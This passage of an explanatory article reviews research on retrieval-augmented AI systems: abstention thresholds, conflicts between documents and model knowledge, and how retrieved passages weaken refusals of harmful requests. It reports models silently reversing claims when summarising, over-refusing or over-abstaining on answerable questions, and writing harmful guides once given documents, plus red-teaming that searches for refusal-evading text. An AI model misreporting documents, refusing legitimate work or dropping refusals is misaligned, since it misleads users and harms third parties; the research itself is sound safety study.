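| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 18% | 48% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 30% | 53% |

The models date from 2024, and the sample is so small that one answer moves the overall rate by almost a percentage point. Even so, the table shows why a single error rate is a poor guide to what needs fixing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong equally often, but nearly all of Claude's errors came from insufficient passages, while about half of Flash's came from misusing passages that contained the answer, so better retrieval would have helped Claude far more than Flash.

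Even with better retrieval, most errors can still come from questions that the passages don't answer. Suppose the charity's retriever finds sufficient passages for 60% of questions, and the model is wrong on 5% of those and 40% of the rest. The error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 3% + 16% = 19%. If the charity buys a retriever that finds sufficient passages for 80% of questions, the rate falls to 4% + 8% = 12%, and two thirds of the remaining errors come from questions without sufficient passages. If it instead keeps the old retriever and halves the model's wrong answers on those questions, the rate falls slightly further, to 3% + 8% = 11%.

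The example also overstates the new retriever's benefit by holding the 40% fixed. The questions a good retriever still misses are likely to be the obscure ones, on which the model's guesses are worse. Some questions have no answer in the charity's files, and no retriever can help with those.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Let B be the benefit of a right answer, C the cost of a wrong one, and p the chance that the answer is right. If abstaining is worth zero, answering is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. The assistant should answer only if this is above zero, which gives

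p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a system should answer only when its chance of being right is above one half. C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind for recognition systems in 1970, and Pham Van and Tran (2026) applied it to retrieval in *Don't Pick a Winner*. On both test sets used for this comparison, their system did better with this threshold than when it always answered.

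Suppose the assistant is 70% sure of the charity's opening hours and 70% sure of a deadline for challenging an eviction. A wasted trip would harm a tenant about as much as the right hours would help, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50% and the assistant should give the hours. If missing the deadline would do nine times as much harm as knowing it would do good, the threshold is 90% and the assistant should abstain.

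Abstaining rarely has zero value. If its value is A, the condition becomes p > (A + C) / (B + C). A is positive if a tenant told "I don't know" can reach a caseworker instead, which raises the threshold, and negative if the tenant gives up, which lowers it. The charity's telephone line is always busy, so its assistant should answer somewhat more readily than one backed by a staffed help desk.

Models have a default confidence threshold for answering, which may not suit the builder. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, tends to answer once its confidence passes about 39%. That threshold would be right if a wrong answer lost about 0.6 points for every point a right answer gained, a penalty far too lenient for questions about eviction deadlines. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that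 tests state the required confidence in the prompt along with a matching penalty, such as nine points for a wrong answer at a threshold of 90%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty fits the model to a single level of acceptable risk, and presents a training method meant to make models follow whatever threshold the prompt contains.

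All of this depends on a reasonable estimate of p, and a model's stated confidence is often inaccurate. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), models reported maximum confidence in more than 73% of responses, but their accuracy was only 40% to 69%.

### Getting models to abstain at the right times

A system that checks whether the passages are sufficient and abstains when they aren't would lose many correct answers. In Joren and colleagues' tests, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages, often because they knew the answer from training or could supply one missing fact. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions.

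Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those with the highest predicted risk. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct was 2% to 10% higher for Gemini, GPT and Gemma than when using confidence alone. The gain varied by test set, and Gemma showed none on Musique. A builder can lower the risk cut-off, without retraining the model, to get fewer but more reliable answers.

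Training a model to abstain worked worse. The researchers fine-tuned a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples. For 400 questions whose passages were insufficient, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". On Musique, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples all had answers, and the model seems to have learned mainly to answer.

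Later tests found that models sometimes answer when they should abstain and abstain when they should answer. Muhamed and colleagues altered answerable questions and their passages to introduce ambiguities, contradictions, gaps and false premises. The best of more than 30 models abstained for the correct reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for it with one document, and 47.4% with several. Models noticed a problem more often than these scores suggest, because the scores also required them to name the right kind of flaw. GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3% of the single-document cases that called for it, but it also abstained on more than 60% of questions that were still answerable despite slight flaws. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) likewise found models abstaining when the documents did contain the answer. An assistant that abstains too often looks safe in a test made up only of unanswerable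 questions, but tenants would soon stop using it.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the unanswerable half fell from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, so for most models the loss in correct abstention was small compared with the gain in accuracy.

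All nine did worst on questions that left out something essential, such as which Georgia the user meant when asking for its capital. Many tenants' questions are like this, because the answer depends on the type of tenancy, which the tenant hasn't mentioned. An assistant that asks for the type will help more than one that searches again. Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when the search results indicated that a question had no answer. The charity could therefore add a page listing the subjects its leaflets don't cover.

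Google has built the sufficiency check into a product. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system in which one component compares the retrieved text and a draft answer with the question, lists what is missing, and triggers another search for it. The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. Repeated searching can raise the chance of finding sufficient passages, the first factor in the error formula, but it can't help when the answer isn't in the files.

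*MARO* (2026) notes that most tests count a response as either an answer or an abstention, even though a model can decline and then answer anyway. If the assistant says that the leaflets don't cover the question but that tenants usually have 28 days, a tenant will remember the 28 days.

### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

In May 2024, Google's search summaries advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. Pham Van and Tran point out that the advice was faithful to a joke the system had retrieved from a forum thread. The passage was sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, and the model had almost certainly learned in training that glue doesn't belong in food.

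*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early measurement of such conflicts, paired each of 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places with a passage containing the answer. It then altered the answers in the passages, by amounts ranging from slight to absurd, and compared each model's response with the one the model gave without a passage.

| Model | Adopted a wrong passage when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the passage was right |
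|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

The models often accepted a mistaken passage over a correct memory, but rarely rejected a correct passage in favour of a mistaken memory. This bias toward the passage may still help in ordinary use, because most passages in a well-maintained document store are right. Wu and colleagues filled their test with errors and warn that the rates they measured do not reflect real use.

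The size of an error affected whether GPT-4o repeated it. One passage gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. Without the passage, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. When the researchers changed the passage to 300 mg, GPT-4o still answered 20 mg, but when they changed it to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. The model's prior knowledge protected against the tenfold error but not the 50% one, which a reader is also less likely to notice.

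Adding four more passages to each question made GPT-4o less likely to adopt the wrong answer (38.3%, down from 58.2% in the matching single-passage test). But with the extra text, Claude Opus used the correct passage less often (77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%).

Newer models are no less likely by default to repeat false information they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the false answer 98% to 99% of the time. These rates aren't comparable with ClashEval's, because the models could correctly answer only about half of the questions on their own. The questions were mostly trivia about films, books and similar subjects. When they had first answered the question themselves, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about 85%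 of the time, and less often for well-known facts.

The instruction had a much larger effect. The same three models followed the false sentence only 6% to 12% of the time when told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. They always followed it when told to use only the document. Two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still followed it 51% and 71% of the time when told to rely on their own knowledge. A builder who writes "answer only from the documents" to prevent invented answers therefore also removes most of the model's resistance to a false document.

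Models can also fail in the opposite way, by misreporting or refusing to summarise a document that contradicts them. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with or contradicted the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had repeated nearly every false sentence about films, summarised only 66.7% of the contradicting documents faithfully. Many of these concerned health misinformation or social bias, subjects on which safety training is strongest, and Claude openly declined to summarise 46.6% of those. One training version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim in 46.9% of such documents without telling the reader. Either failure would be a problem for a caseworker who needs an accurate summary of a landlord's false claims.

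### Whether a model should always follow the document

Following the document is easiest to justify for a private policy. If the charity helps only tenants in three boroughs, its policy page is the authority, and anything the model learned about other charities is irrelevant. Following the document also lets the charity correct an answer by replacing a page, and avoids relying on the model's judgement in fields where it is poor. Pham Van and Tran tested their own system, which weighs documents against what the model knows, on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. The model alone was wrong on 60% of them. With one of the two models they tested, the system scored 2.0 (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions), while a system that only read the documents scored 11.4.

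It is harder to tell which source is right when a law has changed. Suppose a new law cut the period for disputing a deduction to 14 days. A model trained after the change would answer correctly from memory, but will be wrong if it follows an old handbook. A model trained before the change will be wrong if it relies on memory instead of the new leaflet. The assistant has the same two numbers in both cases, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which is current. The page's revision date and the date of the model's training data are better evidence. The model's outdated memory may also be the harder error to correct. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), passages persuade models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute, which include many of the facts for which people add retrieval.

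Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule can suit every document store. If a share π of the passages is right, the score of any fixed rule is

π × score on right passages + (1 − π) × score on wrong passages

With one of their two models, methods that followed the documents scored roughly +70 on right passages and −65 on wrong ones. If 95% of the passages in a store are right, such a method scores about 63, and second-guessing the passages can add little. If only half are right, it scores about 2. Their system lets the builder set π, and it improved most on fixed rules when many passages were wrong and the model knew the subject. The charity could reasonably set a high π for a leaflet it revised this month and a lower one for the handbook.

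A misprinted drug dose is a strong argument against always following the document, but it doesn't show that the model should follow its memory instead. Suppose that when a hospital's documents and the model disagree, the documents are right nine times for every time the model is. A page gives ten times the usual dose, and a gap that large is 20 times as likely if the page is wrong and the model is right as in the reverse case. The odds become 9 to 20, which gives the page a 31% chance of being right and the model 69%. If the assistant must be at least 90% sure before giving a dose, it should give neither. It should report that the page conflicts with the usual dose and send the user to a pharmacist. If it silently gave the usual dose and cited the page, the nurse might get the right number, but nobody would learn about the misprint and correct it.

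## Whether a model still refuses harmful requests once it has documents

Documents can also affect whether a model declines harmful requests, even when the documents themselves are harmless. Suppose a man asks the charity's assistant how to find out where his former partner has moved. The underlying model would probably decline in an ordinary chat. But the assistant's retriever first adds whatever the charity's files contain on the subject, perhaps a leaflet about rehousing after domestic abuse, and with that text in its prompt the model may no longer decline.

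A fair test compares a model's responses to the same harmful request with and without retrieved passages. The instructions should be as similar as possible, and the passages should come from ordinary documents that no attacker has altered. Retrieved passages could plausibly make answers safer by tying them to vetted text, but until 2025 there was little evidence either way, because research on RAG safety had mostly studied attackers who plant documents.

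### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) compared eleven models' answers with and without retrieved documents. They gathered 5,592 harmful questions in 16 categories, from malware and fraud to tailored financial advice. For each question, a keyword search picked the five best matches from about 20 million passages of English Wikipedia. Each model answered once from its own knowledge, once when told to use only the passages, and once when told to use both. The researchers used Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for recognising unsafe content, to judge the answers.

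The table shows the percentage of answers that were unsafe when the models were told to use only the passages. Letting them also use their own knowledge made almost no difference. The "all questions" column is a weighted average of the two columns to its right, since 94.7% of the sets of five passages were harmless and 5.3% included a harmful one.

| Model | No passages | With passages, all questions | With harmless passages | With a harmful passage |
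|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 22.0% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
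| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 38.8% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Eight of the eleven models became much less safe. Llama-3-8B went from about 17 unsafe answers to more than 500.

Without passages, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 categories, most often when asked for legal advice, malware or financial advice. With passages, it gave them in all 16. Much of that increase follows from the totals, since the 17 unsafe answers without passages were unlikely to cover 16 categories, while the 500 with passages easily could. More importantly, the rate rose in every category, including misinformation, adult content and political campaigning, where the model had previously been safe. The same passages changed other models in different categories, so a builder can't predict the new weak spots from the documents alone.

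Many of the questions that drew unsafe answers without passages still did so with them, and the passages added new failures. The models' safety ranking stayed roughly the same, so An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. This is only a rough guide. Three models gave unsafe answers at the same 0.3% rate without passages, but with passages one rose to 1.0% and the other two to about 9%.

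The exact rates depend on the automated judge, which agreed with a second automated judge 85% of the time. A long answer on a sensitive subject is harder to classify than a refusal, so the judge's errors probably affect the rates measured with passages more than those measured without. These errors are unlikely to account for a thirtyfold increase.

The study's definition of harm matters more to a builder like the charity. The study assumed that no system should answer any of its questions, and its categories include the unauthorised practice of law. An and colleagues acknowledge that answering legal questions might be acceptable when the document store consists of statutes. The charity built its assistant to explain tenants' rights. It would want some of the answers that this test might count as failures, but it would still want the assistant to refuse to trace a former partner.

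### Harmless passages, harmful answers

Harmful information from Wikipedia can explain only part of the rise in Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. An and colleagues had two models look for passages that answered the harmful questions, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Such passages appeared in only 5.3% of the sets, mostly in response to questions about malware. Even if every such set had turned a refusal into an unsafe answer, the rate of unsafe answers would have risen by only 5.3 percentage points, but Llama-3-8B's rose by 8.9. Of its unsafe answers, 82% came with harmless passages.

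All the models did worse when a passage was harmful, but the topic may explain part of that difference. Malware was one of Llama-3-8B's weakest areas even without documents.

One request was for a guide to escaping the police in a high-speed chase. The search returned five passages, including a history of car chases, an article about a fugitive bank robber and, because it shared words with the request, a passage about Spitfire pilots evading faster German fighters. None gave advice on escaping the police. Llama-3-8B refused the request without the passages but wrote the guide when given them. Most of the guide's points appeared in none of the passages, though the model did turn a sentence about police GPS trackers into a suggestion for the fleeing driver. In another case, a model used a passage on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial.

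The charity therefore can't rely on checking each leaflet for dangerous content. Even if its files contain no methods of tracing people, the leaflet on rehousing might lead the model to offer some that it learned in training.

A single passage noticeably changed the models' behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse. But the effect isn't universal. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five open models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* and got mixed results from passages that were on topic but lacked the harmful answer.

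### Models that seemed unaffected

Documents barely changed the results for Zephyr, Gemma and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for different reasons. Zephyr is a Mistral model that its developers trained further without safety alignment. Even without documents, it gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the questions, so there were few refusals for documents to undo.

Many of Gemma's apparent refusals of harmful requests were probably failures to find an answer in the documents, which made the model seem safe. An and colleagues gave each model 445 harmless questions along with passages that contained the answers. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and declined 22.2%, often wrongly saying that the passages had nothing relevant. The other ten models answered 64% to 78% correctly and declined fewer than 5%. A model like Gemma could become less safe if its developer made it better at reading documents,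 or if the builder gave it documents that were easier to use.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on the harmless questions, 77.8%, so its low rate of unsafe answers can't be explained the same way. Its unsafe answers still roughly tripled with passages, from about 17 to 57. Its results are the study's best evidence that a model can use documents well and still refuse nearly all harmful requests.

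Documents can also cause unwanted refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text in the retrieved passages could make models refuse harmless questions, though the effect depended on the model. If the charity's leaflet on harassment quotes a landlord's threats, the assistant might refuse to help the tenant who received them. This tendency would improve a model's score on a test that includes only harmful requests.

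### Attacks found without documents

Before releasing a model, providers usually red-team it, meaning that people or programs look for inputs that make it misbehave. An and colleagues tested whether attacks found on a model without documents also work once it has them. They used two programs that search for text to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. They ran both programs on 50 requests that Llama-3-8B had refused both with and without documents, and on another 50 for Mistral v0.3.

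Most of the attacks that worked on Llama-3-8B alone failed once it was given retrieved passages, however many it received. Mistral showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. This is reassuring for builders worried about attacks already in circulation, but a provider's red-teaming of the model alone is a poor guide to which requests will get past the deployed system.

Running the search with passages in place produced more effective attacks. These also weakened somewhat in testing, because the added text changed the retriever's query and the model received different passages from those used in the search. Both programs needed access to the model's internal calculations, which most attackers don't have.

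### Agents that search for themselves

In An and colleagues' study, the system retrieved passages for every question. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents, which decide whether to search and what to search for. The researchers built one agent that searched Wikipedia and two that searched the web, and ran each with five models. For four of the models, they also tested versions with weights edited to suppress refusals.

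The table shows how often each system refused 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, an existing test set. It leaves out the second web agent, whose results were similar for most models. The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterward.

| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Web | Web, safety prompt | Refusals suppressed, no search |
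|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 84% | 55% | 77% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 97% | 88% | 87% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 95% | 81% | 87% | 79% | 78% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 76% | 89% | 94% | not tested |

Every agent refused less often than the same model without search. The margins of error are mostly between 5 and 10 points, so the differences between Wikipedia and the web are uncertain for most models, but the overall drop is clear. With web search, refusals also fell on SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks, from 82% to 62% for Llama and from 75% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini.

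These figures measure the effect of the whole deployment layer, not just the documents, because an agent also has instructions to search and summarise that the plain model lacks. An and colleagues kept the instructions more similar with and without documents, so their study is a better test of the documents alone. Yu and colleagues' study is closer to what users of a search assistant encounter.

The safety prompt raised refusals on XSTest in 11 of the 15 combinations of agent and model. None fully returned to its refusal rate without search, though Llama's Wikipedia agent came within a percentage point. With GPT-4o-mini and Wikipedia, refusals fell further, from 85% to 76%, so a builder who adds such a prompt needs to test it on the model they are using.

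Yu and colleagues say in their summary that agents often behave less safely than models whose refusals have been suppressed. Several agents did refuse less often than the suppressed models on questions about bias, but none of the Wikipedia or web agents did so on the two sets of harmful requests, XSTest and SafeArena. Only Llama with vector search, in a supplementary test, refused harmful requests less often than its suppressed version. Its refusals fell from 97% to 68% on XSTest, where the suppressed version refused 78%, and from 82% to 36% on SafeArena, where the suppressed version refused 54%.

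A model that stops refusing a request may still give a harmless answer. An automated judge also scored each response for harm from 1 to 5, where 5 was best. On XSTest, where a 4 meant an answer free of harmful content, GPT-4o-mini's average fell only from 4.93 to 4.73 with web search, so many of the requests it stopped refusing must have received fairly harmless replies. On SafeArena, where a 3 meant ambiguous or low-level help with the harmful task, Mistral's average fell further, from 4.16 to 3.25.

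Yu and colleagues then varied the retrieval, using Llama. One retrieved document caused most of the decline, and further documents made it only slightly worse. Tripling the share of relevant documents that the search found neither restored nor further reduced refusals, so the charity can't expect a better retriever to fix this. On 250 harmless prompts, web search made no significant difference to how harmful the answers were. Most tenants would therefore notice no change, and the charity would not learn of the problem from their complaints.

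Model size mattered more. With Wikipedia, the refusal rate on XSTest prompts fell from 99% to 68% for the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and from 100% to 94% for the largest (27 billion). On SafeArena, it fell by 58 percentage points for the smallest and 21 for the largest. As Yu and colleagues stress, the gap remains at every size, but it shrinks considerably as the models get larger. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

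### Bias and fairness

The same agents scored worse on bias. The judge rated answers to questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, with 5 as the best score. Gemma's average fell from 4.83 to 2.22 with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 4.28 to 3.54.

Some of this decline may reflect more direct answers rather than more prejudice. When asked whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence, Llama without search called the issue complex, then gave figures showing that most victims are women. With Wikipedia, it answered that women are overwhelmingly the victims. Yu and colleagues present the second answer as an example of bias, although they acknowledge that statistics support it. A charity that advises people fleeing abuse might reasonably prefer the more direct answer.

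Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, had more control over the documents because they filled the document stores with known shares of biased material. They tested models on three tasks: predicting whether US students had scored high or low on a reading exam, answering questions that invite a stereotype, and continuing conversations that mention a person's identity. In the fully biased exam records, every girl had a high score and every boy a low one. Biased responses appeared when only 20% of a store was biased, and most models became less fair as the share rose.

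Removing all the biased material did not fully solve the problem. Hu and colleagues found that, even with clean document stores, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models made less fair predictions on the exam task than they did without documents. The two GPT models also became less fair on questions about age, gender and social class. The passages seem to have made the models more likely to commit to an answer instead of saying "I don't know", as in the tests of insufficient passages described earlier. If a story mentions an older and a younger tenant and doesn't say which one forgot to pay the rent, "I don't know" is the only correct answer. A more confident model may name the older tenant, even if no document contains the stereotype that older people are forgetful.

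The exam result is harder to interpret because girls score higher on average in reading exams of this kind. If the clean records kept the real scores, a model could learn a real difference from them and still do worse on a measure that requires equal predictions.

Checking only for the best-known biases may also not be enough. With GPT-4o, biased material about nationality or sexual orientation made answers about race less fair, even when the material about race was unbiased. GPT-4o-mini did not show the same links, and answers in a few categories became fairer when the store contained unrelated biases. Each category had at most 100 samples, so the particular links may be due to chance.

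The Llama 2 models looked fairer than GPT-4o on the stereotype questions partly because they declined more of them, and the study counted a refusal as unbiased. Llama-2-7B declined about 10% of the questions even without documents.

### Current models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and many are small. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the larger Gemma models give some reason to expect a smaller effect in the strongest models of 2026, but GPT-4o, a leading model in its day, became more than three times as likely to answer unsafely. Few tests put the same harmful requests to current frontier models with and without retrieval. Providers' terms of service may be one obstacle for outside researchers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken those terms.

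Providers can run such tests on their own models, but the results they publish may not isolate the effect of documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports several kinds of harmful-request test. The two names refer to one model released with two levels of safeguards. The figures below were measured without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products.

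| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no system prompt | 94.67% harmless responses |
| Harmful requests, with the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service | 99.53% harmless responses |
| 61 malicious requests to a coding agent, ten attempts each | 90.3% refused |
| 112 harmful tasks for an agent that operates a computer | 85.71% refused |

The first two rows compare the same model with and without a provider's system prompt. The prompt cut the failure rate from 5.3% to 0.5%, so a deployment layer can also make a model much safer. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34%.

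The difference between the first row and the lower rows can't simply be attributed to tools, because the requests were different too. The results for another model, Claude Opus 5, show how much this matters. It refused 93.75% of the computer tasks but only 83.6% of the coding requests, the reverse of the newer model's order. Stricter refusals can also block legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

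The system card's table of contents lists no test of refusals with web search or retrieved documents. Anthropic already has a large set of harmful requests and a way to grade the responses. Running that set with search off and then on would show whether search changes how often the model refuses.

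## Why documents and tools can weaken refusals

The charity might reason as follows about the man who wants to find his former partner:

1. The underlying model declines to help him in an ordinary chat.
2. The charity's files contain nothing that would help him.
3. Adding harmless text to a request does not change whether the model declines it.
4. So the assistant will decline to help him.

The argument is valid, but its premise that harmless text makes no difference is false. The charity can check how the model behaves in an ordinary chat, but that tests G(i′ + q), whereas the assistant produces G(i + D + q). Both use the same weights, which guarantee the same behaviour only on the same input. Models learn to refuse from examples, and An and colleagues point out that developers have designed safety training mainly for requests without documents. A request to write an answer from sources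 looks different from those examples, so the refusals may not carry over.

Safety filters, separate models used only to flag harmful text, have a similar weakness. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents changed the filters' decisions on 10.9% of user requests and 8.4% of answers, mostly for the worse.

At least four things could explain why the added text weakens refusals. The documents may contain the harmful answer. Text on a related subject may prompt the model to recall harmful information from its training. A long input may weaken refusals whatever it contains. The format of the task may also cue the model to carry out the request.

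### Testing the documents

Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed RAG-Safety-Bench, published in September 2026, to separate the effects of giving a model the answer, giving it related text and lengthening its prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the benchmark's 346 harmful questions, which cover 20 categories, from Wikipedia articles that contain at least part of the answer. The researchers gave each question to five open models in four conditions: without documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same subject that lacked the answer, and with random harmless articles. They supplied the articles directly, so a model could not appear safe just because a retriever had missed the article with the answer.

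If documents make the models less safe only by supplying the answer, then only the article with the answer should have this effect. If related text also prompts the models to recall the answer, the related articles should make them less safe too. If length alone is enough, even the random articles should.

All five models gave unsafe responses most often when they had the article with the answer, and random articles produced the safest behaviour overall. With related articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often than without documents, and only Qwen gave them clearly more often.

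The table instead shows the percentage of questions for which the model gave the specific harmful information the researchers were looking for.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
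| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Qwen gave the expected information about as often with related articles as without documents, but the judges found its responses more harmful with the articles, so it must often have included other harmful material.

These were ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a document store can hold answers to harmful questions without anyone having planted them. Whether a document is harmless depends on the question. The charity probably has a leaflet that tells tenants owed a deposit how to find the address of a landlord who has disappeared. The same advice could help the man find his former partner, so even the premise about the charity's files is doubtful.

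Models that were better at using documents were not more likely to pass on harmful information from them. Phi was the best at using harmless documents, answering 91.9% of ordinary questions correctly when it had the right one, but it was one of the two models least likely to pass on harmful information. Across the five models, the two measures were negatively correlated (−0.70), though five models are too few to rule out chance.

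A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three automated judges flagged it, and the judges often disagreed. Llama Guard and WildGuard had an agreement score of 0.66 (1 is perfect), but their scores with ShieldGemma were only 0.47 and 0.48. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses to questions about fraud, while the other two flagged about 15%. However, the pattern across the four conditions was similar with each judge, so it is more reliable than any single rate.

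### Unwilling or uninformed

A model can decline a harmful request because the request is harmful or because the documents lack the answer. Phi was asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it responded that the subject was inappropriate and suggested where to seek help. When given random articles, it apologised that the documents were about gardening. Both responses are safe, but only the first shows that the model declined because the request was harmful.

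Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that models generally refused for lack of information more often when given related articles, and more often still when given random ones. The random articles therefore look safe partly because the models had been told to answer only from the documents, which didn't contain the answer. Such a refusal may disappear when someone adds the right file. If the man asks his question and the assistant replies that the leaflets don't cover it, the charity has learned little about how the assistant will respond once the leaflet on missing landlords is uploaded.

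An automated judge sorted the refusals by reason and agreed with human readers about 85% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the readers thought the response was not a refusal, because the model had said it lacked the information and then answered anyway.

### Whether related text prompts recall

Qwen did this with one question about dispersing a chemical agent. Without documents, it refused. With related articles, it responded that they lacked the details, then listed considerations for dispersing the agent. With random articles, it responded that they were irrelevant and stopped. The related text seems to have led Qwen to use information from its training that it would otherwise have withheld.

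An and colleagues had already found this with harmless passages, and eight of their eleven models became much less safe. The newer benchmark showed a clear effect in only one of five models. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results.

One difference is the kind of question each study used. RAG-Safety-Bench's questions require specific facts from particular articles. The models may never have learned many of these facts, and related text can't help a model recall something it never learned. An and colleagues' questions included general requests, such as the one for a guide to escaping the police, which a model can answer by combining common knowledge. They also included requests for legal and financial advice, which the newer benchmark leaves out.

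The models also differed. Llama-3-8B became much less safe in the older study, but its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no such change with related articles on the newer benchmark. Better safety training might explain the difference, but so might the change in questions.

The instructions are a less likely cause. Telling a model to use only the documents should discourage it from answering from memory, and the newer benchmark included this instruction in all three conditions with documents. But lifting that restriction barely changed An and colleagues' results.

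Recall has been shown to be a risk in some models so far, but how often it happens depends heavily on the model and the questions. The charity could test its assistant by asking it harmful questions that the leaflets touch on but don't answer.

### Whether length alone is enough

The random articles in RAG-Safety-Bench are evidence that length alone does not explain the unsafe responses, but the benchmark did not match the lengths of its documents. In one published example, the article with the answer had about 9,200 characters, the three related articles totaled 33,900, and the three random ones totaled 8,300. Still, the condition with the most unsafe responses used a single article, while the related condition nearly always used three. If length were the main cause, the related articles should have led to more unsafe responses.

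Much longer inputs can make a model refuse more or less often. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues added up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of padding to harmful tasks for AI agents. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's summary, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5's stayed high.

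GPT-4.1-nano also got worse at harmless tasks, completing about 40% of them instead of 80%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. A model that can no longer follow a task may decline it without detecting any harm.

The content of a long input also affects whether a model refuses. Maskey and colleagues found that when some retrieved passages were harmful, going from three passages to seven made models refuse harmless questions more often, by roughly 20% to 25%.

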